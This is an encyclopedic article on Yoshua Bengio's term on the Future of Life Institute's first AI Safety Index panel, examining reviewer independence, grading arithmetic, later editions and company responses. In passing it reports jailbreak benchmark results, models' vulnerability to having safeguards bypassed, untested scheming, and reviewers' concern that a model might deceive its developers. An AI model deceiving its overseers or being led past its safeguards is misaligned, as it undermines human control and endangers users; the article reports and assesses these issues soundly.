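# Yoshua Bengio as a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

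## The AI Safety Index and Bengio's one term on its panel

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, publishes it, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The first edition appeared on 11 December 2024 and covered six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Three more editions have followed, in Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent AI researchers, sat on only the first panel.

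FLI is an advocacy group that also grades AI companies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI says that AI companies should meet safety standards, just as airlines and drug makers do, and that it is working to bring this about. It gives grants and runs public campaigns. Its operating budget comes from an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin funded in 2021, and it accepts no donations from AI companies.

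The Future of Life Institute (FLI) designed the Index for both companies and the public. In its report on the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), FLI said it aimed to encourage responsible development by making safety practices visible, praising good ones and pointing out gaps. The idea is that a company that trails a rival on, say, outside testing of its models then has a reason to catch up. On the web page for the same edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), FLI added that the public should be able to tell "genuine safety measures from empty claims". In a comment for that page, Bengio called such evaluations "an essential step in holding firms accountable for their safety commitments".

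Bengio brought considerable standing to the project. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, and was still its scientific director in December 2024. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks requested by the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit, so he already knew the research on the dangers that the companies' policies address. FLI's list of press coverage includes a story from the Chinese outlet Sina whose headline, in translation, introduced the Index as the one "in which Bengio participated".

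### The reviewers and their task

FLI's staff spent about six months collecting evidence on each company and arranged it in grading sheets. Volunteer reviewers read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. FLI encouraged them to add short justifications and recommendations. They could also draw on what they already knew, but they did not have to inspect a company or test a model. The role was brief, since evidence-gathering ended on 27 November 2024, two weeks before publication.

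Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who was then FLI's president, invited the seven panellists. FLI wrote that it favoured academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest. Five were university professors. The other two were Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth-led advocacy group.

| Reviewer, December 2024 | Position at the time | Later panels |
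|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila | None |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | None |
| David Krueger | Université de Montréal; Mila | All three |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal; Mila | All three |
| Jessica Newman | University of California, Berkeley | Summer 2025, Winter 2025 |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode Justice (now Encode) | All three |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | All three |

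Bengio left the panel between the first and second editions. In section 3.5 of the *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025), the Future of Life Institute wrote that he had "stepped back due to time constraints from competing professional commitments" and gave no other reason. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads a research group on AI alignment at MIT, took his place. Kasirzadeh paused her work on the Index at the same time because of a family emergency, which left six people on the panel.

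Bengio has not returned to the panel. He is not among the eight reviewers for the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), or the seven for the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The later grades are therefore other reviewers' judgements, including those that made news in July 2026, when reviewers faulted four companies for weakening their pledges to pause development. Even the December 2024 scorecard reports averages across reviewers, so none of its figures is Bengio's own.

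### What "independent" means here

FLI calls its panel independent in every edition. "Independent" could mean that the reviewers have no stake in the companies they grade, that they have no ties to FLI, or that they came to the evidence without a settled view on how dangerous AI is. The panel meets the first standard much better than the other two.

#### The graded companies

None of the seven reviewers worked for a graded company in December 2024, according to the biographies in FLI's report. FLI disclosed that Kasirzadeh had earlier been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. Bengio's biography lists a university, research institutes and public advisory bodies. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing an alternative to the companies' systems, which might count as a kind of competing interest, but he launched it six months after the grades came out.

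FLI has old or indirect links to the companies. According to the March 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*, Elon Musk gave FLI an initial $10 million, and FLI then made its first grants in 2015. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it finished second from last in the first Index, so it is hard to see any favouritism. The other link is Victoria Krakovna, who sits on FLI's board and whom FLI listed in 2023 as a research scientist at DeepMind. She has not been a reviewer, and the link matters only because FLI picks the evidence that reviewers see.

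FLI's claim about its reviewers is fair in this sense of the word. FLI also seems to intend this sense, since it said it preferred academics to people from industry in order to reduce conflicts of interest.

#### The publisher

Ties to FLI are more common, and Revanur's is the clearest. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists an award to her organisation, Encode, in the same year as the first Index. The institute's grant page, *Encode* (2025), gives the amount as $250,000 for general support. Revanur has graded all four editions. In Summer 2025, FLI wrote that it had chosen panel members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", which is true of her only if a grant from the publisher does not count as a conflict. The same Wikipedia article placed Russell on FLI's scientific advisory board in 2022, though the record shows no money involved.

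FLI has also funded Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. When LawZero launched on 3 June 2025, it named FLI among the donors that had supported the project during its "incubation phase", but gave neither an amount nor a date for the donation (LawZero, 2025). No public source shows whether the money came before, during or after the two weeks in which Bengio was grading. Fortune (2026) still listed FLI among LawZero's backers in January 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a member of FLI's board, has donated to LawZero separately.

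If ties to FLI did sway a reviewer, they would probably lower the grades, because FLI campaigns for regulation and poor grades help its case. One of the headline findings in 2024 was that companies could not resist the pressure to cut corners without independent oversight, which is close to what FLI argues elsewhere. But Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has little need of FLI's approval, and grading carelessly could damage his reputation. FLI also published the grading sheets with links to the original sources, so anyone who suspects that a grade is unfair can check the same material.

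The money is probably the smaller part of FLI's influence. FLI decided which companies to grade and which 42 indicators, or items of evidence, to collect. It wrote the rough grading guide for each domain, and its president picked the graders. Even a reviewer with no connection to FLI would have graded the companies FLI chose, using its guide and the evidence it selected.

#### A prior view of AI risk

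Bengio had taken a public position on AI risk well before he joined the Index's panel in 2024. FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio is first in FLI's list of prominent signatories, and Russell is second. The letter also called for shared safety protocols overseen by "independent outside experts", a role similar to the one both men took on as reviewers.

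Bengio had come to this position recently. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that progress had sped up unexpectedly, that his opinion had changed, and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". That counts somewhat in his favour as a grader, since it showed that evidence could change his mind. But by December 2024 he was not new to the question of whether the companies were being careful enough.

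He has held the same view since. On 22 October 2025 FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence, and its newsletter listed Bengio and Russell among the signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Bengio signed ten months after his grades appeared, so his signature shows his position but cannot have bound him as a reviewer.

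FLI then made endorsement of the statement one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain of the Index's Winter 2025 edition, which Bengio did not grade. FLI thus assessed companies partly on whether they supported an FLI campaign, and at least one reviewer on that panel, Russell, had signed the statement. The effect on scores was probably small, though perhaps not zero. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, this one would make up a tenth of one of six domains, which is at most about 0.07 points on the four-point overall scale. Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed, according to FLI, finished 0.02 points ahead of Meta. Reviewers could weight indicators as they liked and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so no outsider can tell whether the signature put Z.ai ahead.

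The first edition had nothing so blatant, but a reviewer's prior views could still affect the grades. If a reviewer thinks every company is reckless and marks each one a grade lower than a colleague would, the averages fall but the order of the companies stays the same. A strict panel therefore distorts the grades more than the ranking, and a reader who doubts the panel's outlook can still learn something from the ranking. However, some indicators reward agreement with that outlook. In 2024 they included what company leaders had said in public about catastrophic risks and how the companies had lobbied on safety regulation. A company whose executives talk about AI the way Bengio does could gain on its rivals on those indicators.

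The problem is sharpest in the existential safety domain, which covers companies' plans for keeping very powerful AI under human control. Russell commented in 2024 that the current technical approach might never support the necessary guarantees and could be "a dead end". Someone who believes that will find it hard to give any company's plan a good grade, however carefully written. He may well be right, but a low grade given for that reason mostly reflects a judgement about the whole field rather than about the company.

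### How mixed the panel was

Five of the panel's seven members also came from two connected academic circles. Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj all belonged to Mila, and Krueger worked in Bengio's university department. Russell and Newman were both at Berkeley, where Krueger was also affiliated with the research centre that Russell directs. Colleagues often disagree, and there is no sign that these reviewers coordinated their grades, but the panel offers weaker confirmation than seven strangers would. FLI acknowledged more generally in 2025 that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably influence assessments".

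The panel's interests were arguably broader than those of its two most famous members. Several reviewers were known for their work on AI's current harms or on ordinary questions of governance. Revanur's organisation mobilised young people on algorithmic bias, Maharaj's laboratory studies ecological risk and responsible AI, and Kasirzadeh is a philosopher who works on AI's effects on society. Newman compares national AI policies and studies how to hold developers accountable. One of the index's six domains dealt entirely with current harms, and FLI picked a subset of the reviewers to grade it.

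This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the grades came from people who care only about human extinction, but a weaker one to anyone who suspects the panel had already made up its mind about the companies. People who worry about biased algorithms and people who worry about losing control of AI can agree that the industry needs outside pressure, and Revanur's group campaigned for regulation, as FLI does. None of the seven biographies describes a critic of AI regulation or a defender of the companies' approach.

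## How the December 2024 grades were made and what they showed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began gathering evidence on 14 May 2024, mostly from public material such as research papers, company policies, news stories and the results of other groups' safety tests. It wanted each of its 42 indicators to cover conduct that researchers and policymakers widely accept as responsible, and to distinguish the companies from one another. It therefore left out any precaution for which it could not find clear evidence of a difference, such as a safeguard that every company had or that none disclosed.

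Governance has ten indicators, current harms nine, safety frameworks eight, risk assessment six, transparency five and existential safety strategy four. All six domains count equally towards the overall score, so if a reviewer gives equal weight to the indicators within a domain, each existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as a governance one.

FLI also sent the companies a survey of 85 questions, including seven boxes for clarifications. The topics ranged from staff background checks to the highest probability of a global catastrophe that a company would accept before pausing development. Only xAI and Zhipu AI filled it in. FLI passed their answers to the reviewers, labelled as the companies' own claims. Zhipu AI, for example, said it watermarked everything its models generate, but the reviewers noted that it did not seem to document this on its website.

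### From evidence to grades

FLI asked the reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, against a described standard and not just against the other companies. In its rubric for risk assessment, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the risk. To earn a C in existential safety, a company needed a strategy that would probably prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI. An A required "strong quantitative guarantees". If Russell was right about the limits of the current approach, no company could have earned an A without changing its technology.

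The reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and they did not always follow the rubric closely. Under the safety frameworks rubric, a company could get a D for a framework it was still developing. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had all pledged to write one, and xAI told FLI that it had started and had chosen some thresholds. All three still averaged 0.35, an F. The lowest grade above an F is worth 0.7, so each company must have received an F from at least half of the reviewers.

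FLI picked one subset of the panel to grade current harms and another to grade existential safety strategy. It invited all seven reviewers to grade the other four domains, though some graded only the subjects they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders. FLI averaged their grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

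### The survey penalty and the bonus that FLI dropped

FLI made one adjustment itself, lowering the transparency score of companies that did not engage with the survey, which appears to mean all four that did not fill it in. It told the reviewers to ignore the survey when they graded that domain, so that no company would be penalized twice.

The size of the penalty is unclear. In the main text of its report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls it one grade step, such as from a C+ to a C, which is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points. In the grading sheet, FLI told reviewers it would deduct one grade point, which is a full letter. A one-step penalty lowers a company's overall score by about 0.05 points, and a full-point penalty lowers it by 0.17. Both effects are small, but the difference could determine whether the penalty kept Anthropic out of first place in transparency, where it scored 1.63. Adding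 back one step would give Anthropic about 2.0, still behind xAI and Zhipu AI, while adding back a full point would give it 2.63 and first place. The main text is probably more reliable because FLI wrote it after the grading, but FLI did not publish the scores from before the deduction.

FLI's account of a bonus it planned and then dropped is also inconsistent. In the grading sheet, FLI promised xAI and Zhipu AI, as smaller companies, an extra third of a grade *step* after the averaging. It later decided against this for simplicity and wrote that the decision did not affect the ranking. That is right for a third of a step, which is roughly 0.1 points. But the main text describes the bonus as a third of a *point*, which would have lifted Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32. The promise may also have affected the grades, because it gave reviewers who wanted to make allowances for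 Zhipu AI's size a reason to leave that to FLI.

### The scores

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety strategy | Governance and accountability | Transparency and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | B- (2.83) | D+ (1.67) | D+ (1.57) | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.63) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.50) | D- (0.80) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.68) | D (1.13) |
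| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | D+ (1.68) | D- (0.90) | D- (0.93) | D+ (1.43) | D- (0.88) |
| Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D (1.18) | C (2.17) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | F (0) | D (1.00) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.57) | C (2.23) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.18) | F (0.35) | F (0.17) | D- (0.80) | F (0) |

Anthropic's overall score works out like this:

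(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) ÷ 6 = 12.79 ÷ 6 = 2.13

The same calculation gives the published figures for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but slightly higher figures for Zhipu AI (1.125 against a published 1.11) and Meta (0.667 against 0.65). Rounding in the domain scores cannot be the cause, because it could shift an average by 0.005 at most, and FLI gives no explanation. The discrepancies do not change either company's letter grade or rank. FLI corrected the report's wording in May 2025 but left all the scores unchanged. For instance, it had originally credited "Meta and Meta" with offsetting their carbon emissions, where it meant Anthropic and Meta.

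The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Scores are rounded down to the nearest letter grade, so Anthropic's 2.67 in risk assessment is a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. Google DeepMind's 1.68 in governance is a D+, just below the 1.7 needed for a C-. The Future of Life Institute still rounds down, and a 2.66 on its latest scorecard is also a C+.

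Rounding down makes the letters look somewhat harsher than the numerical grades behind them. If half the reviewers give a company a C and half give it a C+, it gets a C. Had FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Google DeepMind would have got a C- overall, and Meta, with 0.65, would have got a D-. Tom's Guide put Meta's F in its headline, and TIME also reported it, but Meta was only 0.05 points short of a D-. The letters can also hide differences. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both got a D+, although their scores were 0.23 points apart, more than twice the gap between xAI's D- and Meta's F. FLI's short summary of the Index gives the domain grades only as letters, so readers need the full report to see how close some of them were.

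### The reviewers' reasons

In **risk assessment**, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI led because they had tested more rigorously for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The reviewers singled out OpenAI's uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, and Anthropic's work with government AI safety institutes. Meta had tested its model before release, but not for persuasion, scheming or the ability to act autonomously. xAI scored zero. It told FLI that two outside firms had tested its model for dangerous capabilities, but it had published no substantial results, and the reviewers evidently gave it no credit for those tests.

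The **current harms** domain relies most on measurements. One benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, consists of 5,694 tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a refusal rate of 93%, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro 82%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 63% and Meta's Llama 3.1 59%. FLI also used two tests of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In one, run by the company Scale, GPT-4o broke the rules 67 times, Claude 16 times, Llama 10 times and Gemini 8 times.

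Meta did much better than OpenAI against jailbreaks but scored lower in the domain overall (1.18 against 1.68). The reviewers objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. They also looked at watermarks, carbon emissions and whether companies train their models on users' conversations.

One of FLI's headline findings was that "all the flagship models" were vulnerable to such attacks, but the grading sheets support this for only three of the six. FLI had no jailbreaking results for xAI or Zhipu AI, and the OpenAI model in both tests was GPT-4o, whereas FLI listed o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship. The finding may well be true of the other three models too.

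Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published safety frameworks by then. The reviewers considered all three inadequate to protect the public, though not useless. They preferred Anthropic's because it explained in more detail how the company would carry it out. None was specific enough about when the company would pause. Several reviewers also wanted outsiders to check compliance, since otherwise nobody could trust a company's own account of its risks.

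Anthropic scored highest in **existential safety strategy**, with 1.57. According to the reviewers, no company had an official strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. They thought Anthropic understood the technical problems well, including the risk that a model might deceive its developers, but that its approach was unlikely to be enough. They found OpenAI's published principles reasonable but did not regard them as a plan. Google DeepMind's safety team had posted useful updates on its research, but the reviewers did not take these as the whole company's position. Zhipu AI had published no strategy and scored zero.

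On **governance**, Anthropic did best because its founders deliberately built a structure that makes it easier to put safety first. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses part of its board. The reviewers also liked OpenAI's original nonprofit structure, but worried about its shift towards profit and its disbanding of safety teams. They thought being part of Alphabet limited Google DeepMind's freedom to put safety ahead of profit. xAI is legally a public benefit corporation, but it had no internal board to review important releases.

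xAI scored highest on **transparency**, with 2.23, although it had published no risk assessments, a gap that the reviewers criticised. It did well partly because the domain rewards lobbying for regulation and warnings about catastrophic risk. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and had backed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lobbied against. xAI had also answered the survey, so it avoided the penalty for not responding. Meta scored zero, mainly because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed fears of extreme risk.

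This one domain put Meta last. Across the other five, Meta averages 0.80 and xAI 0.45. For a reader who cares more about what companies do than about what their leaders say and lobby for, xAI probably belongs last.

### What is known of Bengio's own grades

Very little is known about how Bengio graded. In its summary of the results, the Future of Life Institute attributes comments to "one expert" or "a reviewer" without naming them. The grading forms in the appendix are blank, with a dash where each letter grade or justification would go. The institute also does not list who graded which domain.

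The Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted Bengio, Krueger and Russell on its web page for the edition. Bengio's comment was about holding firms accountable and named no company, domain or grade. Krueger called it "horrifying" that the companies had no strategy to avert a disaster that their own leaders predict, and Russell said that their safety work was not yet very effective. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), FLI's press release, has the same three quotations. Maharaj was more specific and argued in a TIME interview that Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could improve their risk assessments by adopting existing guidelines.

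Bengio may have graded existential safety, since FLI calls the people who did so "technical reviewers" and he would be an obvious choice for that group. One of these reviewers wanted companies to move towards logical or quantitative guarantees of safety. That comment resembles Russell's public statement, but someone else could have written it.

An F is worth zero and no grade is lower, so an average of zero means that every grader gave an F. If Bengio graded risk assessment, he therefore gave xAI an F there, and if he graded existential safety, he gave Zhipu AI an F. Meta's zero in transparency is less informative, because the survey penalty may have reduced a slightly higher average to zero. Every other score in the table is compatible with many different grades from him.

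### How far one reviewer could move a result

Bengio's influence on the results has a limit that can be calculated without knowing his grades. The smallest number of graders FLI reports for a domain is four, in which case each grade counts for a quarter of the domain score. If one grader changes a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score moves by 0.25 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.04. A reviewer who graded all six domains and changed the company's grade by a full letter in each would move its overall score by 0.25 with four graders per domain, or by 0.14 with seven.

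By the same figures, if Bengio was one of four graders and marked a company a full letter below the average of the other three, removing him from the panel would raise that domain score by 0.25.

Anthropic finished 0.58 points ahead of Google DeepMind, so it would have stayed first even if one reviewer had marked Google DeepMind two full letters higher in all six domains, which adds 0.50. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by only 0.23. One reviewer could have narrowly reversed that order by raising OpenAI a full letter in every domain without changing Google DeepMind's grades, which would have put OpenAI at 1.57 and Google DeepMind at 1.55. This would require exactly four graders in each domain, including that reviewer every time. With five, Google DeepMind would have stayed ahead.

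The order at the bottom of the table is less secure. Meta finished 0.10 points behind xAI, and one of the four reviewers could have closed that gap by raising Meta's grade a full letter in three domains. Some overall letter grades could have changed even more easily. OpenAI scored 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+, and would have received a D if one reviewer had graded it a letter lower in a single domain.

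## Later grades and the companies' responses

FLI has published three more editions since the one Bengio graded. Of the six companies in that first edition, four scored higher in Summer 2026 than in December 2024 and two scored lower. The Summer 2025 figures below come from the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

| Company | December 2024 (the only edition Bengio graded) | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
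|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
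| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The Summer 2026 edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's homepage in early December 2026. FLI calls the Index biannual and released the last winter edition in December 2025, so a fifth edition may come out soon.

### Why the scores are not a clean time series

A change in grade across a row doesn't necessarily reflect a company's progress, because FLI changed what it measured. The first edition had 42 indicators, Winter 2025 had 35 and Summer 2026 had 37. Governance went from ten indicators to four, while the transparency domain, which FLI now calls Information Sharing, went from five to ten. FLI also dropped carbon offsets from the list.

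These changes alter how much any one action affects a company's score. In 2024 whistleblower protection was one of ten governance indicators, so at equal weights it made up a sixtieth of the overall score. Whistleblowing now accounts for three of the four governance indicators and an eighth of the overall score. A company with a good whistleblowing policy would therefore score higher today than in 2024 even if it had changed nothing.

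The review panel also changed. After Summer 2025, FLI added Sharon Li, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, to the panel of six. By Summer 2026, Hadfield-Menell and Newman had left, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, had joined. The grades given by the four reviewers who served throughout would show changes over time better, but they are confidential.

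Bengio's departure alone cannot explain the jump in scores between the first two editions. Suppose that he and Kasirzadeh, who left at the same time, had both graded OpenAI a full letter below everyone else in every domain, though there is no evidence that they did. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, replacing those two with people who graded like the rest would have raised OpenAI's score by 0.29. If each domain had only four graders, including both of them, the score would have risen by 0.50. OpenAI actually gained 0.78. A change of reviewers could, however, account for all of Google DeepMind's gain of 0.21.

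DeepSeek's scores are especially hard to interpret as a record of its conduct. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 in a year, although the company published no safety framework and never answered the survey. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek with contributing to safety standards and noted that its employees had become more outspoken about risk, which seems too little to explain such a large rise. By then FLI was also giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and Zeng had joined the panel. Either change might have led to more generous grades for Chinese companies, but reviewers still had the guide and Zeng was still on the panel in Summer 2026, when all three Chinese companies' scores fell.

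The last two editions are the easiest to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Summer 2026 edition kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. Six reviewers graded both editions. For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI also gave reviewers a comparison of the indicators with state laws such as California's SB 53, but told them not to treat it as a rubric.

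A change in letter grade can mean very little. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary. One reviewer grading the company a letter lower in a single domain could cause a drop of that size. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C. FLI's report lists OpenAI's new grade as a C in the tables and a C+ in the text.

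Anthropic's overall letter grade stayed the same between those two editions, and its score fell by only 0.01, but its grade changed in every domain. The company dropped from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and from an A- to a B+ in information sharing, and rose in the other four. Its safety frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised it for weakening its pause commitment.

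The gap between the top three companies and the rest is a more reliable finding, because it is too large for changes of a few hundredths of a point to erase. Sabina Nong, who works on the Index at FLI, told reporters in December 2025 that there were "two clusters of companies", according to The American Bazaar. The same three companies have led every edition, in varying order. Third place was 0.21 points ahead of fourth in 2024, 0.53 ahead in Summer 2025, 0.91 in Winter 2025 and 0.69 in Summer 2026.

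### Public statements

A company can respond to the Index by making a public statement, answering FLI's survey, or changing its safety practices, and it can do one without the others. xAI answered the survey in 2024 but did not reply to TIME's questions about its grade, while Mistral criticised the Index in 2026 but did not answer the survey. A company can also talk to both reporters and FLI without changing how it tests its models.

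The first edition drew little public reaction from the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI did not respond to TIME's requests for comment, and TIME could not reach Zhipu AI. Anthropic had ranked first, so embarrassment does not explain the silence well.

Google DeepMind told IEEE Spectrum, for the article *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (13 December 2024), that its safety work extended beyond what the Index captured. This is surely true, and FLI accepts the general point. Its reviewers mostly see what companies disclose, so they cannot easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. For instance, FLI does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish the details. But Google DeepMind had a chance to fill the gaps through the survey, and in 2024 it only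 referred FLI to material that was already public.

Google DeepMind replied to the press again in December 2025, as did OpenAI and xAI. All three had also answered the survey for that edition of the index.

The most substantial objection came from Mistral, a French company that entered the Index in Summer 2026 and finished last. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the Index penalises open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a danger.

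Mistral has a point about the current harms domain. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. Four other indicators are benchmarks, and running a benchmark on the model as released doesn't measure the effect of controls that a customer adds later.

But this accounts for little of Mistral's result. If reviewers had given it a C in current harms, the same as OpenAI, its overall score would have risen by at most a third of a point, from 0.33 to about 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral also got an F in risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance. A company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, as Meta had done. It arguably has more reason to test a model before release, because it cannot take the model back.

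### Answers to the survey

Companies have become more willing to answer the Future of Life Institute's questions. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI, two of the six companies, answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to public sources, and OpenAI, according to the institute, "decided not to support this project".

OpenAI reversed its decision in the next edition and answered the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists responses from three of the seven companies: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also responded in Winter 2025, bringing the total to five of eight. In Summer 2026, five of nine companies responded, with Meta answering for the first time and xAI missing its first survey.

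Participation has grown only among the six companies that FLI has graded since the start. All six have now answered at least once, but only Z.ai has answered every time. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI added later, have never answered.

Max Tegmark, now FLI's chair, treats participation as a sign of influence. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the companies' willingness to take part "shows that they care". He may know things about those discussions that outsiders don't, but he named no company or decision, and he runs the organisation whose influence is in question. The share of companies taking part also fell slightly, from 63% in Winter 2025 to 56% in Summer 2026.

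Companies also have more mundane reasons to answer the survey. It is much shorter, with 35 questions in Summer 2026 compared with 85 in 2024, and answering it improves a company's grade. FLI penalised companies for not engaging in 2024, and it now counts survey engagement as one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. FLI said in a July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind partly by sharing information for the Index.

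Answering the survey has little direct effect on a company's score, since at equal weights one indicator in that domain is worth at most about 0.07 points overall. Meta gained much more than that (0.22) in the edition in which it first answered, and xAI lost much more (0.52) in the edition in which it stopped. The answers can also give reviewers evidence for other indicators. Sixteen of the latest survey's questions are about whistleblowing, and xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F when it did not respond. But reviewers also had other complaints about xAI, including its chatbot Grok's reported mass generation of sexual images of children.

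A company's survey answers have some value even if the company changes nothing, because FLI publishes them in full. In the latest survey, FLI asks about each outside evaluator's financial and commercial ties to the company, which helps readers decide how far to trust a safety test. But FLI acknowledges that it cannot independently check what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

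Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. Reviewers then told it to assess such risks before broad internal use. The companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism, although a reviewer could mark them down for not disclosing.

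### Changes in practice

Several companies have made changes that the Index's reviewers wanted. There is no public evidence that the Index caused any of the changes below, such as a company saying it acted because of its grade. The Index's influence can therefore be judged only by the timing of the changes and the strength of other explanations.

#### Whistleblowing policies

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is probably the best evidence in the Index's favor. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI as the only company to have published its policy. By Winter 2025 Anthropic had shared more details of its own policy and promised to release a public version soon. It had done so by June 2026, when FLI finished collecting evidence for the next edition. Anthropic published after the topic had become prominent in the Index and a rival had received credit, which is how FLI hopes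 the Index will work.

Anthropic could easily have published the policy anyway. California had passed SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers at large AI developers, and publishing a policy that the law already requires a company to have takes little extra work. Anthropic may also have planned to publish before FLI asked. The promise shows that the subject came up in its dealings with FLI, but not who raised it or why Anthropic agreed.

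In Winter 2025 FLI also advised Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. None had done so by Summer 2026, and FLI repeated the recommendation to all three. Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine companies with a published policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details, through the survey or in related documents.

Publishing a policy is also a limited change. Reviewers found that even the best policies included little about how a company would investigate a complaint, and they judged that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. They were harshest on Meta because it was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company, though they thought its written policy was reasonable.

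#### Safety frameworks

Meta and xAI had no framework to show in December 2024, but both had published one by Winter 2025, which the Future of Life Institute listed as progress. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a stronger explanation for this than the Index. Both companies signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven months before the first grades, and pledged to publish a framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

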